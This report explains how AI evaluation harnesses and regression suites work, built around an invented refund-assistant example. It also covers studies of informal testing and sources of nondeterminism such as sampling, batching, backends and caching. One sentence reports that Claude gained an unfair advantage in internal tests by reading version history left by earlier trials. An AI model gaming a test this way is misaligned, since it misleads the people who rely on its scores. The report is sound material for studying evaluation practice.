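# Evaluation harnesses, regression suites and monitoring: making tests of AI systems repeatable

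## What an evaluation harness does, and what it means for a test to repeat

An evaluation harness is software that runs test cases against an AI system, records what happens, grades each result and adds up the grades. The name comes from ordinary programming, where a "test harness" is the set of scripts and stand-in components used to run code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers adopted the term for code that runs a model on a standard set of tasks, as Macedo recounts in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

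Many of the systems that now go through such harnesses rely on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies that build on these models keep changing their products, for example by rewriting an instruction, adding a function or moving to a newer model. After each change, the team needs to know whether the product got better or worse. A conventional software test compares the output with an exact expected result, since the same input should give the same output. A language model can word its answer to the same request differently each time, for reasons that range from deliberate random sampling to the hardware, and many different wordings can be right. The team therefore has to decide which aspects of the result should stay the same when it repeats a test.

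### A refund assistant and one of its test cases

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support assistant that handles refunds, and the shop's engineers test it on 200 cases. The assistant can look up customers and orders, file returns, and hand a conversation over to a human. This setup closely resembles *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Its retail part has 115 tasks and a mock database of 500 users and 1,000 orders.

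A test case is one input together with its success criteria. The case below is adapted from a task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a transcript of that task.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The database holds a delivered order for a tablet at $989.70. The customer paid with a gift card, which is still on file. The customer's profile also lists a Mastercard. |
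| Input | Instructions to the simulated customer: return the tablet and ask for the money on the Mastercard. If the assistant explains that this is impossible, accept the gift card. |
| Expected final state | The order's status is "return requested", the return covers only the tablet, and the refund goes to the gift card. Nothing else in the database differs from the start. |
| Graders in code | Compare the final database with the expected one. Check that the assistant looked up the customer's identity before it filed the return. |
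| Grader that is itself a language model | Did the customer agree before the assistant filed the return? Did the assistant give the right reason for refusing the Mastercard? |

The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file, and a helpful-sounding assistant can easily get this wrong. In the *LedgerAgent* transcript, the agent at first offered the customer the Mastercard refund, and an automatic policy check between the agent and the database stopped it.

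The test case depends on the instruction to accept the gift card. If the simulated customer could accept on one run and refuse on another, the database would end up in different states and the grader would have no single correct result to compare against. Yao and colleagues spent much of their effort preventing this. They rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final database state was possible under the policy, ran every retail task more than 40 times, and rechecked the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

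### From input to score

A trial is one attempt at one test case. Before each trial, the harness wipes the database and reloads the starting state, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) prescribes. Anything left over from an earlier trial can make the score too high or too low. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which the company's model, Claude, gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

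Next the software assembles the prompt from the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, and the customer's first message, in that order. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which here include the refund policy. The retail policy from τ-bench, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), is an example of such a policy. It requires the model to find the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, to list the details of any change to an order and get an explicit yes, and to make at most one tool call at a time.

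The model receives all this and returns either a reply to the customer or a structured request to use a tool, such as one that fetches an order. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the agent harness does. This is the software around the model that supplies its tools and manages its input. It fetches the order, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. In a successful trial, this loop repeats several times as the assistant looks up the customer, finds that the tablet was bought with a gift card, explains the policy, waits for the customer to agree and files the return. The evaluation harness keeps the transcript, which is the full record of the trial, including every tool call.

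A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge. The main check in the refund case looks in the database and ignores the assistant's closing message, because "your refund is on its way" doesn't prove that the return was filed. Checking the database also means the same return passes even if the customer phrases the request differently or the assistant looks up an extra order. But Yao and colleagues concede that their own database check would pass an agent that filed the return without the customer's consent, so the refund case also has graders for the transcript.

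Finally, the harness turns verdicts into a score. If the shop counts a case as passed only when every grader passes it, and 190 of the 200 cases pass, the score is 95%. With several trials per case, the team can either average the success rates or measure how often the assistant succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues call the second measure pass^k, the probability that all *k* trials of a case succeed. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, the estimate for that case is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. The harness then averages these estimates over the cases.

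The two summaries can differ widely. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial but only about 25% in all eight of eight trials. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all eight trials only about 2% of the time. It must have solved some tasks reliably and rarely solved others, which an average doesn't show. For a shop, the stricter number is arguably the better measure, because a customer with a refund problem can't pick the best of several conversations.

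The two kinds of harness are easy to mix up, and usage has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began when one author could not get a single consistent explanation of the words at a machine-learning conference. In Macedo's account, the agent harness runs an inner loop, in which each step depends on the result of the last, while the evaluation harness runs an outer loop over the cases and collects grades. The evaluation harness also resets the database and often supplies the simulated customer, so Macedo's claim that it acts only after the fact is slightly too simple. The shop's customers use the agent harness every day and never touch the evaluation harness. A score always reflects both the model and the agent harness. *How good is your harness?* found that, on one benchmark of command-line tasks, choosing the best agent harness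 raised scores about as much as choosing the best model.

### Same output, same score, same conclusion

Suppose the engineers run the 200 cases twice without changing anything. They might want identical outputs, the same score within some margin, or only the same conclusion when they compare two versions of the assistant.

Researchers made similar distinctions before language models dominated the field. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, use the example of two neural networks that classify handwritten digits. A repeat experiment reproduces the outcome if every image gets the same label as before. It reproduces the analysis if some labels differ but the same network is again significantly better in the same statistical comparison. The middle sense, a matching score, is closer to what *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*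 (2019) calls statistical replicability, which means that the result holds under statistically identical conditions.

AI systems rarely produce identical output twice on tasks that take many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software problems, running each set-up ten times. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences grew into different solutions. For the same set-up, the scores of the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove random choice. A gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

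A conclusion can hold even when the scores behind it change from run to run. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) reports three complete repeats of one evaluation on two models that operate software through its on-screen interface. Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 73.11, 70.78 and 70.51, and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored 63.42, 61.97 and 61.92. Neither model got the same score twice, but Qwen led by 8.6 to 9.7 points each time.

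When models perform similarly, their ranking can also fail to repeat. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly redrew the sample of prompts and ranked the models again. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the redraws, but the leader kept first place in only 68%, which is hardly surprising because it was measured on only three prompts. More worrying, switching to an equally defensible rule for merging repeated measurements changed four of the eight rows in the table, without any new model output.

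The conclusion matters most to the shop, because its engineers are deciding whether to release the new prompt or keep the old one. Suppose the old prompt passes 191 cases on one run and 188 on the next, while the new one passes 171 and then 174. No two transcripts match and no score repeats, but both runs support keeping the old prompt. Exact repetition helps engineers track down a particular failure, but it doesn't make a verdict right, since a wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because the rest had problems such as wrong answer keys, answers that broke the stated policy, or ambiguous instructions. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since incorporated a broad set of fixes from users into its tasks.

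### Capability and regression

How a team should read a score depends on why it built the test. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do and should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which check whether the system still does what it used to and should nearly always pass. A regression is something the system used to do well and now does worse. A regression suite is a maintained set of cases that the team reruns after every change to look for regressions.

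The 200 refund cases are a regression suite. The assistant already handles almost all of them, and the engineers want to know if that changes. Harder requests, such as one from a customer who wants to split one return across two payment methods and then changes their mind, belong in a separate capability set. Once the assistant masters them, they can move to the regression suite. Drawing on their work on Google's coding agents, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) say in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that a suite exists mainly to give confidence that a new prompt, tool or model has not made the agent worse.

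The high pass rate also makes a real drop easier to detect. If every case passed independently with the same probability *p*, the standard deviation of a score on 200 cases would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/200), or about 3.5 percentage points at *p* = 0.5 and 1 point at *p* = 0.98. Real cases are less uniform, but the pattern still holds. A five-point drop is alarming in a suite that usually scores 98% but could easily be noise in one that usually scores around 50%. However, a suite near 100% has little room to show improvement.

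### When the score moves and nobody touched the assistant

The refund suite might score 97% in March and 92% in June even though the shop's prompt and code stayed the same. One possible cause is that the provider changed the model. Most companies reach a model through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it to other programs, and the provider can put a different model behind the same address.

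The test itself may also have changed. Evaluation drift is change over time in the cases, graders, harness or environment that makes scores from different dates incomparable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that had been extensively reviewed before release. Within months, 28 tasks needed repair, and 12 of those had broken since release because software packages, web pages or other outside services had changed. The full set of repairs moved individual scores by up to 12 points and some agents by up to three places, although the overall order of the 19 agents stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means no change). Much of that movement came from fixing tests that had rejected valid solutions, rather than from drift.

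Input drift is harder to notice because the test score may not change, so detecting it requires data from live use. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, customers will ask for refunds on renewals. A suite written before then won't include these requests, so its score may stay at 97% while real conversations go wrong.

To tell evaluation drift from a change in the model, the engineers can check the evaluation without running the model again. They can regrade the stored March transcripts with the June graders; if the verdicts differ, the grading has shifted. They can also run a script that files the correct gift-card return in place of the model. Buchanan and colleagues used this kind of check, rerunning each task's known-correct solution, because the cheaper AI auditors they tried often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*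 (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, makes it a rule to keep grading constant in any comparison between versions or dates. It allows evaluators to adapt prompts when the aim is to find the best a model can do.

The most direct way to test whether the model has changed is to rerun the suite on the March model. This works only if the team used a pinned version, which is fixed by an exact identifier, and the provider still offers it. A version can soon become unavailable, as four of the eight endpoints did within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements.

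## Why teams test AI applications informally

The shop can rerun a suite on the March model only if it had a suite in March, and many teams don't have one. After a change, they type in a few requests, read the replies, and release the change if the replies look right. Researchers have studied this habit by talking to engineers and reading the tests in public code.

### What engineers report

In *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 software engineers who were adding AI assistants to products. Fourteen worked at Microsoft, and a recruiting service found the other 12 at various companies. The researchers worked at Microsoft and GitHub, which sell such assistants. They excluded people with extensive machine-learning experience to see how ordinary software engineers coped.

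Most of the engineers wrote their first prompts in a playground, a web page for trying out a model, and judged the output there. One recalled that the team "just wrote a bunch of crap to see if it worked". Some later became more systematic. Two kept spreadsheets with hundreds of example inputs and outputs, and another ran each test ten times and passed it if at least seven runs succeeded. This rule keeps random variation from causing constant false alarms, but it can also hide a decline. A case whose true success rate fell from 95% to 80% would still pass about 88% of the time.

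For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied systems that already had users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They checked their systems instead with user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five teams built their own benchmark sets, four of them from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

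According to the survey's abstract, 74% of the deployed systems depend primarily on human evaluation. But only 31 people answered that question, and they could choose several methods. Of the 31, 23 used human review, 16 used an LLM judge and 13 used rule-based checks. Their answers don't show which method they relied on most.

Pan and colleagues found participants through their professional networks, events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and social media. Academics led much of the work, but the team included researchers from IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the funders included Google, Amazon and SAP, so companies that sell AI services had a commercial interest in the subject. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

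### What the code contains

Parnin and colleagues concede that people in interviews may describe what they think they ought to do rather than what they do. Public code shows more directly which tests a project keeps. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted about 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks (reusable toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications built with them. They classified a sample of 759 functions by hand.

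Around 1% of the sampled tests targeted a prompt, and about 5% targeted the part of the agent that contains the model. Tests of tools, databases and data-handling code were far more common, making up 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests. DeepEval, a package that can use an LLM judge to score outputs, appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests. If the refund assistant were tested this way, it would have careful tests of the function that files a return and almost no tests of the instructions on when to file one.

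These percentages call for some caution. Hasan and colleagues counted only Python functions that followed the usual naming rules for tests, so a team that keeps its evaluation in a spreadsheet or a hosted service would seem to have none. Ten applications held about 70% of all the application tests, and because the researchers sampled in proportion to size, those ten also dominate the results. On the other hand, the sample leaves out the least-tested projects, since the requirement of at least two test files alone cut the applications from 1,144 to 439.

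In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests of ten popular open-source agents and measured how much of the code the tests reached. They focused on the parts of the agent harness that depend on the model's output, such as the code that reads a tool request and carries it out. On average the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code, with a range from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in this code, the tests caught 34% of them.

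Xiong and colleagues present this as a neglected area and offer a tool to address it, but their own numbers suggest a more general weakness in testing. Tests reached only 49% of lines across the projects. They covered 37% of branches (the alternative paths a program can take at each decision) overall, and slightly more, 41%, in the model-dependent code.

A broader review also found little testing for complicated failures. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Safeguards were common. Of 156 projects whose agents could send data or trigger actions outside the project, 143 had some form of approval or authorization control. But tests of failures that develop over several tool calls were rare. The researchers recorded only whether a safeguard or test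 was visible in the code, not whether it worked.

### Causes of informal testing

Engineers can often recognise a good reply faster than they can write a rule for one. Many different replies can be good, and according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which ones are good can depend on the user, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers. The database check in the refund case avoids part of this problem, but someone still has to judge whether the assistant explained the Mastercard rule clearly. Teams that build coding agents can check their output more easily because they can compile the code and run its tests. By contrast, one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed built an agent for insurance approvals and learned about its errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

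Often nobody has written down what counts as success. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret unusual cases differently. At the shop, they might disagree about a tablet that arrives one day after the return deadline because the courier was late. They have to settle the matter to write a test case, but they can put it off if they only look quickly at a few replies. People also tend to revise their criteria as they grade more outputs. In Parnin and colleagues' study, one engineer graded replies A, B and so on because there were no established guidelines, and another wondered where to draw the line between a correct result and an expensive pursuit of perfection.

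Labeling can also be expensive and slow. One engineer's team paid outsiders to label about 10,000 responses, a job the engineer called "mind numbingly boring". Two teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews needed months to collect and label data. A team that builds voice agents could not use one standard dataset for all its clients, because each client had its own tools and local style of dialogue.

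Running the tests also costs money. In 2023 an engineer put the cost at one or two cents per test. At that price, running the shop's 200 cases ten times each would cost $20 to $40, which is cheap before a major release but adds up if the team runs them after every edit. One engineer in the same study had to stop automating tests because of the cost and ran a small set by hand after large changes. Another had to suspend testing because it slowed the service for real users. Prices and models have changed a great deal since then, but a multi-step agent makes many more model calls per test than most assistants did in 2023.

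There is less evidence on unclear ownership. Parnin and colleagues found that teams stored their prompts in version control, the system that records changes to code, but had no system for tracking how well the prompts performed over time. A test set needs someone to repair cases and decide disputed ones, and that work does not clearly belong to either the engineers who edit the prompt or the support staff who know the refund policy. After trying various arrangements, Anthropic settled on dedicated teams that maintain the shared infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases. A small company may have nobody to spare for maintaining the infrastructure.

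New models also discourage teams from investing in tests. When the prompt or model changed, the engineers with spreadsheets had to update their examples by hand. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and evaluations become tied to one model's behaviour, and that some teams keep an old model running because a newer one would break their agent. A team that expects to switch models in a few months may reasonably doubt that a carefully tuned test set will last. But a test set is also most useful when a new model arrives. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations need weeks to test a new model, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic sells models and benefits from quick upgrades, but the reasoning is sound if the test cases check results, such as the state of the database, rather than one model's wording.

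Finally, informal testing works well when changes are large. Suppose the first version of the refund assistant handles gift-card returns correctly 20% of the time, and a new instruction raises this to 90%. An engineer who tries each version five times has a 99% chance of seeing more successes with the new one. A formal test would take longer to set up and would almost certainly lead to the same decision.

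### When to start

Anthropic acknowledges that teams can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing, intuition and using the product themselves. It developed its coding agent, Claude Code, by first making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users, and added evaluations later. It still advises teams to start early, with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. It argues that teams that wait too long have to work out the success criteria from a live system.

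The Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman would wait longer before using evaluations. They think evaluations make no sense until a coding agent can work on its own codebase and handle routine developer tasks. Until then, they would have developers experiment and follow their hunches, leaving evaluations for a second phase, when the agent has useful behaviour to protect.

The two positions are close on regression tests, since a system that can't yet do anything useful has few abilities to lose. They differ on tests of abilities the system doesn't have yet, which Anthropic recommends writing in advance, partly to find out whether the requirements are clear enough to build. Mullen and Gunderman's advice also depends on an advantage that many teams lack. People who build a coding agent can use it all day and notice when it gets worse. The shop's engineers rarely need to return a tablet, so they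 learn much less from their own use about how customers fare.

An early start therefore makes more sense for the shop, but it could be small. The engineers could write down 20 refund requests with the correct final database state for each, and run them by hand until the assistant is good enough to justify automation. A team can also start late and succeed. According to Anthropic, the team behind Bolt, an AI tool for building apps, started after its agent was already widely used and had an evaluation system within three months. Both sides rely on experience, and neither compares teams that started early with teams that started late.

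### When a few tries are no longer enough

As the product improves, each change tends to have a smaller effect. Suppose a new prompt lowers the refund assistant's success rate from 98% to 93%. An engineer who tries five requests has about a 70% chance of seeing no failures. The engineer would need to try 42 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and one failure would be weak evidence of a drop because the old prompt sometimes failed too. If the shop handles 10,000 refund conversations a month, the drop means 500 more failures each month.

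More users also make human review harder to sustain. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 43% of the deployed systems served hundreds of users a day, while 26% served from tens of thousands to more than a million. About half served mainly the company's own employees, who can often catch a mistake before it does much harm. An expert can check every suggestion from a small internal tool, but not every reply from a busy customer service system. As a compromise, some of the interviewed teams had an LLM judge score its confidence in each response. Experts then reviewed the doubtful responses, and the team checked a random sample of the rest.

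Sharing a prompt also leaves gaps in testing, because each editor tends to test only the part they changed. One engineer might add a rule about gift cards while another shortens the instructions on identity checks. Each tries a few relevant requests and sees good replies, but nobody tries a gift-card return from a customer who hasn't given an email address. Long prompts make such gaps more likely. Of the 33 systems for which Pan and colleagues had data, four used prompts of more than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Their interviews suggested that such prompts grow as teams add exceptions and policy rules. An engineer in Parnin and colleagues' study warned that changing a single word could spoil the whole experience.

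Many teams notice the limits of informal testing only when users complain. Anthropic says this usually happens when many users report that the agent feels worse after a change, and the team can only guess whether they are right. By then the team may have no record of how the earlier version behaved, so it has to reconstruct the old behaviour before it can measure the decline.

### Do sparse tests lead to failures?

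None of these studies establishes that systems fail because their teams test too little. Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a critical blind spot and warn of silent failures. But their example of a smart-home assistant that gets worse after an unannounced model update is invented, and they did not compare failure rates between projects with and without prompt tests. Dai and colleagues say explicitly that the risky situations they list are not confirmed vulnerabilities.

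The production data can't settle the question either. All the systems that Pan and colleagues analysed had reached at least a pilot, and most of the interviewed teams reached that stage without a benchmark set. That might mean formal tests are unnecessary at this stage, or that these teams succeeded because they kept their agents simple and had people check the results. Teams that gave up after a bad release would not appear in the sample. A simple comparison of bug reports across projects could also mislead, because popular projects may have both more tests and more users to find faults.

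The closest thing to direct evidence is an experiment by Xiong and colleagues on 250 past bugs in agent-harness code. Tests from their new generator detected 43 of them, while the best existing generator detected two. The new tool also found 88 previously unknown bugs in current versions of the agents. Better tests would therefore have caught some real faults, but even these missed 207 of the 250. The faults were also in ordinary code, where a test can often clearly pass or fail, so the result may not apply to a prompt edit that makes an assistant slightly worse at explaining a refund.

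## Why the same request can give different answers

An engineer at the shop might see the assistant offer the forbidden Mastercard refund, then send exactly the same conversation again and get the right answer. Some of this variation is deliberate, and some comes from the way servers do arithmetic.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

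*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the refund assistant has written "I can return the money to your" and only two continuations are plausible: "gift" (card), with a score of 2, and "original" (payment method), with a score of 1. Both sentences would be correct, because the customer paid with a gift card. At *T* = 1 the software picks "gift" 73% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at *T* = 2 it falls to 62%. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, so at temperature 0 the software always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

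Above temperature 0, a model selects each token using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers again if it starts from the same seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the seed fixes only those numbers. If the token probabilities shift slightly, the same random number can select a different token.

Some of the newest models don't offer temperature 0, which seems the obvious setting for a repeatable test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature and two related settings that exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous version, gives 1.0 as the only temperature a developer may set. If the shop builds on one of these models, every trial includes some random sampling.

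### Rounding, batches and server load

Where temperature 0 is available, it still doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) trace the problem to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A standard floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits. The sum 0.1 + 10²⁰ would need 22, so the computer drops the 0.1 and stores 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0. If the computer first subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In another demonstration, eight numbers that should add to exactly zero gave 102 different totals over 10,000 random orderings, all extremely close to zero.

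A graphics processor (GPU) computes a model's scores from many long sums, using small programs called kernels. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish, but when it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one request's sum among several cores and combine the partial totals.

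Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. A single core computes 1230 + 4 = 1234 and rounds it to 1230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If another core adds the two 4s first, the total is 1238, which rounds to 1240. In a real model the discrepancy is far smaller, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The order of addition can change with the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server, and a user can't see or control that.

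Many engineers had instead blamed parallel threads, reasoning that the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its share to the total as it finishes. The programmer Simon Willison said in a 2025 commentary on the post that he had believed this. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that an unpredictable order can change a sum, but argues that the calculations behind a language model's scores almost never have this problem, because kernel designers have found efficient ways to combine partial totals in a fixed order. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also produce the same outputs each time.

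The timing of threads can still affect which token the software picks. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that LMDeploy, a program for serving models, breaks exact ties between tokens by a race between threads.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

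Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader would probably pass either answer. On other tasks, a different answer can change the score. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against deterministic inference, cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

### What identical answers cost

A batch-invariant kernel always adds numbers in the same order. For a 1,000-token conversation, for example, Thinking Machines Lab's version of one operation always splits the sum into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232. A standard kernel varies the number of pieces with the load, which keeps more of the GPU busy.

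Giving up that flexibility makes responses slower. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests, each with about 100 tokens of output, to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. They took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better kernel for one operation cut that to 42. The company had made little effort to optimise its code. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another open-source serving program.

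The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of ten ordinary requests joined by one that needs a deterministic answer. All eleven then have to use the slower kernels, and total output per second falls by 56%. This may be why people use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. Researchers are working on faster methods. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to keep their shape constant, because most standard kernels already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape.

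As of late 2026, both vLLM and SGLang offer deterministic inference as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta, lists the models its developers have tested, and warns that it may slow the server down. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar feature that is off by default. Both work above temperature 0 if the request includes a seed, since the kernels fix the probabilities and the seed fixes the draws. But only the server's operator can turn these features on, so if the shop rents its model through a provider's endpoint, its engineers have to accept the provider's settings.

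### Differences between inference backends

A team that runs its own model also has to choose an inference backend, the software that loads the model and generates text with it. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that choice changes benchmark scores. The researchers ran three small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. They compared five backends, which were Hugging Face's Transformers library, two wrappers around it, vLLM, and Ollama, a program for running models locally. They used one type of GPU, 16-bit precision, and four groups of settings, from greedy decoding to each backend's own defaults.

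Under greedy decoding, the average gap from plain Transformers, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from zero for one of the wrappers to 0.055 for Llama on Ollama. Gemma's gap never exceeded 0.010. The gaps were larger under default settings. The researchers attribute about 39% of the variance under those settings to the backend itself and the rest to sampling and differing defaults, though they acknowledge that the split is approximate. Some defaults differed widely, with vLLM stopping after 16 new tokens and Ollama setting no limit.

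Rounding explains only part of the variation that comes from the backend. Llama's results differed by 0.049 between the LangChain wrapper and plain Transformers, although both used the same engine. The researchers attribute this to how LangChain prepares prompts. They attribute a gap of 0.025 for Qwen on vLLM to different kernels, but another possible cause is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. According to their list of defaults, Transformers applies this penalty to Qwen but not to the other two models, and vLLM doesn't apply it at all. The greedy settings listed in the paper include no override for the penalty, and vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly on the other two models.

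Masoudian and colleagues also asked whether the differences were large enough to change conclusions. They called a difference severe if more than 5% of answers switched between right and wrong. Llama's differences were severe in 14 of 16 combinations of backend and settings on four of the benchmarks, and Gemma's in at most four of 16 on any benchmark. But switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the scores changed less than the answers did, and the 5% rule can't show whether a different model would have come out ahead.

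Pape and colleagues ranked five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters under different backends and compared each ranking with the one under Transformers. The rankings matched in 19 of 20 combinations of backend and benchmark. The exception was on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, where Qwen3 4B led a rival by five questions under Transformers but trailed it by one under LMDeploy. Changing the backend can reorder models with such similar scores, but it seldom reversed a clear lead.

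Individual scores could still be badly off. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 78.5% of grade-school maths problems right with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because the Ollama score was the same across twelve seeds. Turning off Ollama's default repetition penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing an extra start-of-text token Ollama had added to the prompt raised it by 7.4. If the shop compares two prompts on the same backend, an error like this affects both. Upgrading the backend between the two runs is more dangerous, because the error may then affect only one.

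### One early token in a long agent run

Once two texts differ by a token, they tend to drift further apart, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In an agent, the difference also affects what happens outside the text. Suppose "Could" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as the first word of the refund assistant's first reply. If it replies "Could you give me your email address?", it then looks up the customer and finds the gift card before it promises anything. If it replies "Sure, I can put that on your Mastercard", it has made a promise that breaks the policy. The simulated customer then responds to a different message and the tools return different data, so the two trials no longer test the same conversation.

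*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often such splits occur in 80 tool-use tasks that took about ten requests each. The researchers used greedy decoding, sent one request at a time so that batches could not vary, and changed only prefix caching. An agent harness resends the whole conversation at every step, and a server with prefix caching reuses its calculations for the part it has already processed. Most serving programs do this by default because it saves time and money, but the server then processes the text in pieces of a different size, which can change the rounding.

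Repeated runs with caching off matched on all 277,280 tokens. With caching on, between 36% and 91% of the tasks took a different course from the uncached run, depending on the model, the backend and the precision of the model's weights. The first difference usually appeared in the opening requests, when the task still had several left. Nearly all the tokens were unlikely to change. In one configuration, the chosen token changed at 19 of the 42 positions where the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other, and at none of the 8,038 positions where they were more than 3 apart. But a long run contains many tokens, and a single near tie is enough to change the run's course.

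When the researchers restored the cache to the same state, the outputs matched exactly, so caching did not make the server behave randomly. As with server load, the difficulty is that the cache's contents depend on earlier requests and the user's own request doesn't specify them.

The changes in wording did not noticeably reduce accuracy. On 500 maths problems, cached and uncached answers differed in wording 45% of the time, but only 12 problems changed between right and wrong. The totals were 459 correct with caching and 453 without, a gap that chance could explain. The tool-use tasks can't show whether the same is true of agents, because these small models solved fewer than one in five of them. Bjarnason and colleagues tested more capable coding agents and found that scores differed between repeated runs, even at temperature 0.

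### What a repeatable run leaves out

On a deterministic server, the shop's engineers could replay a failed refund exactly, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. But a repeatable run is still only one sample of what the assistant does. Suppose that, for the token that decides the answer, "gift" has a probability of 51% and "Mastercard" 49%. A trial with greedy decoding passes every time, but at temperature 1 almost half of the customers in this situation get the wrong answer.

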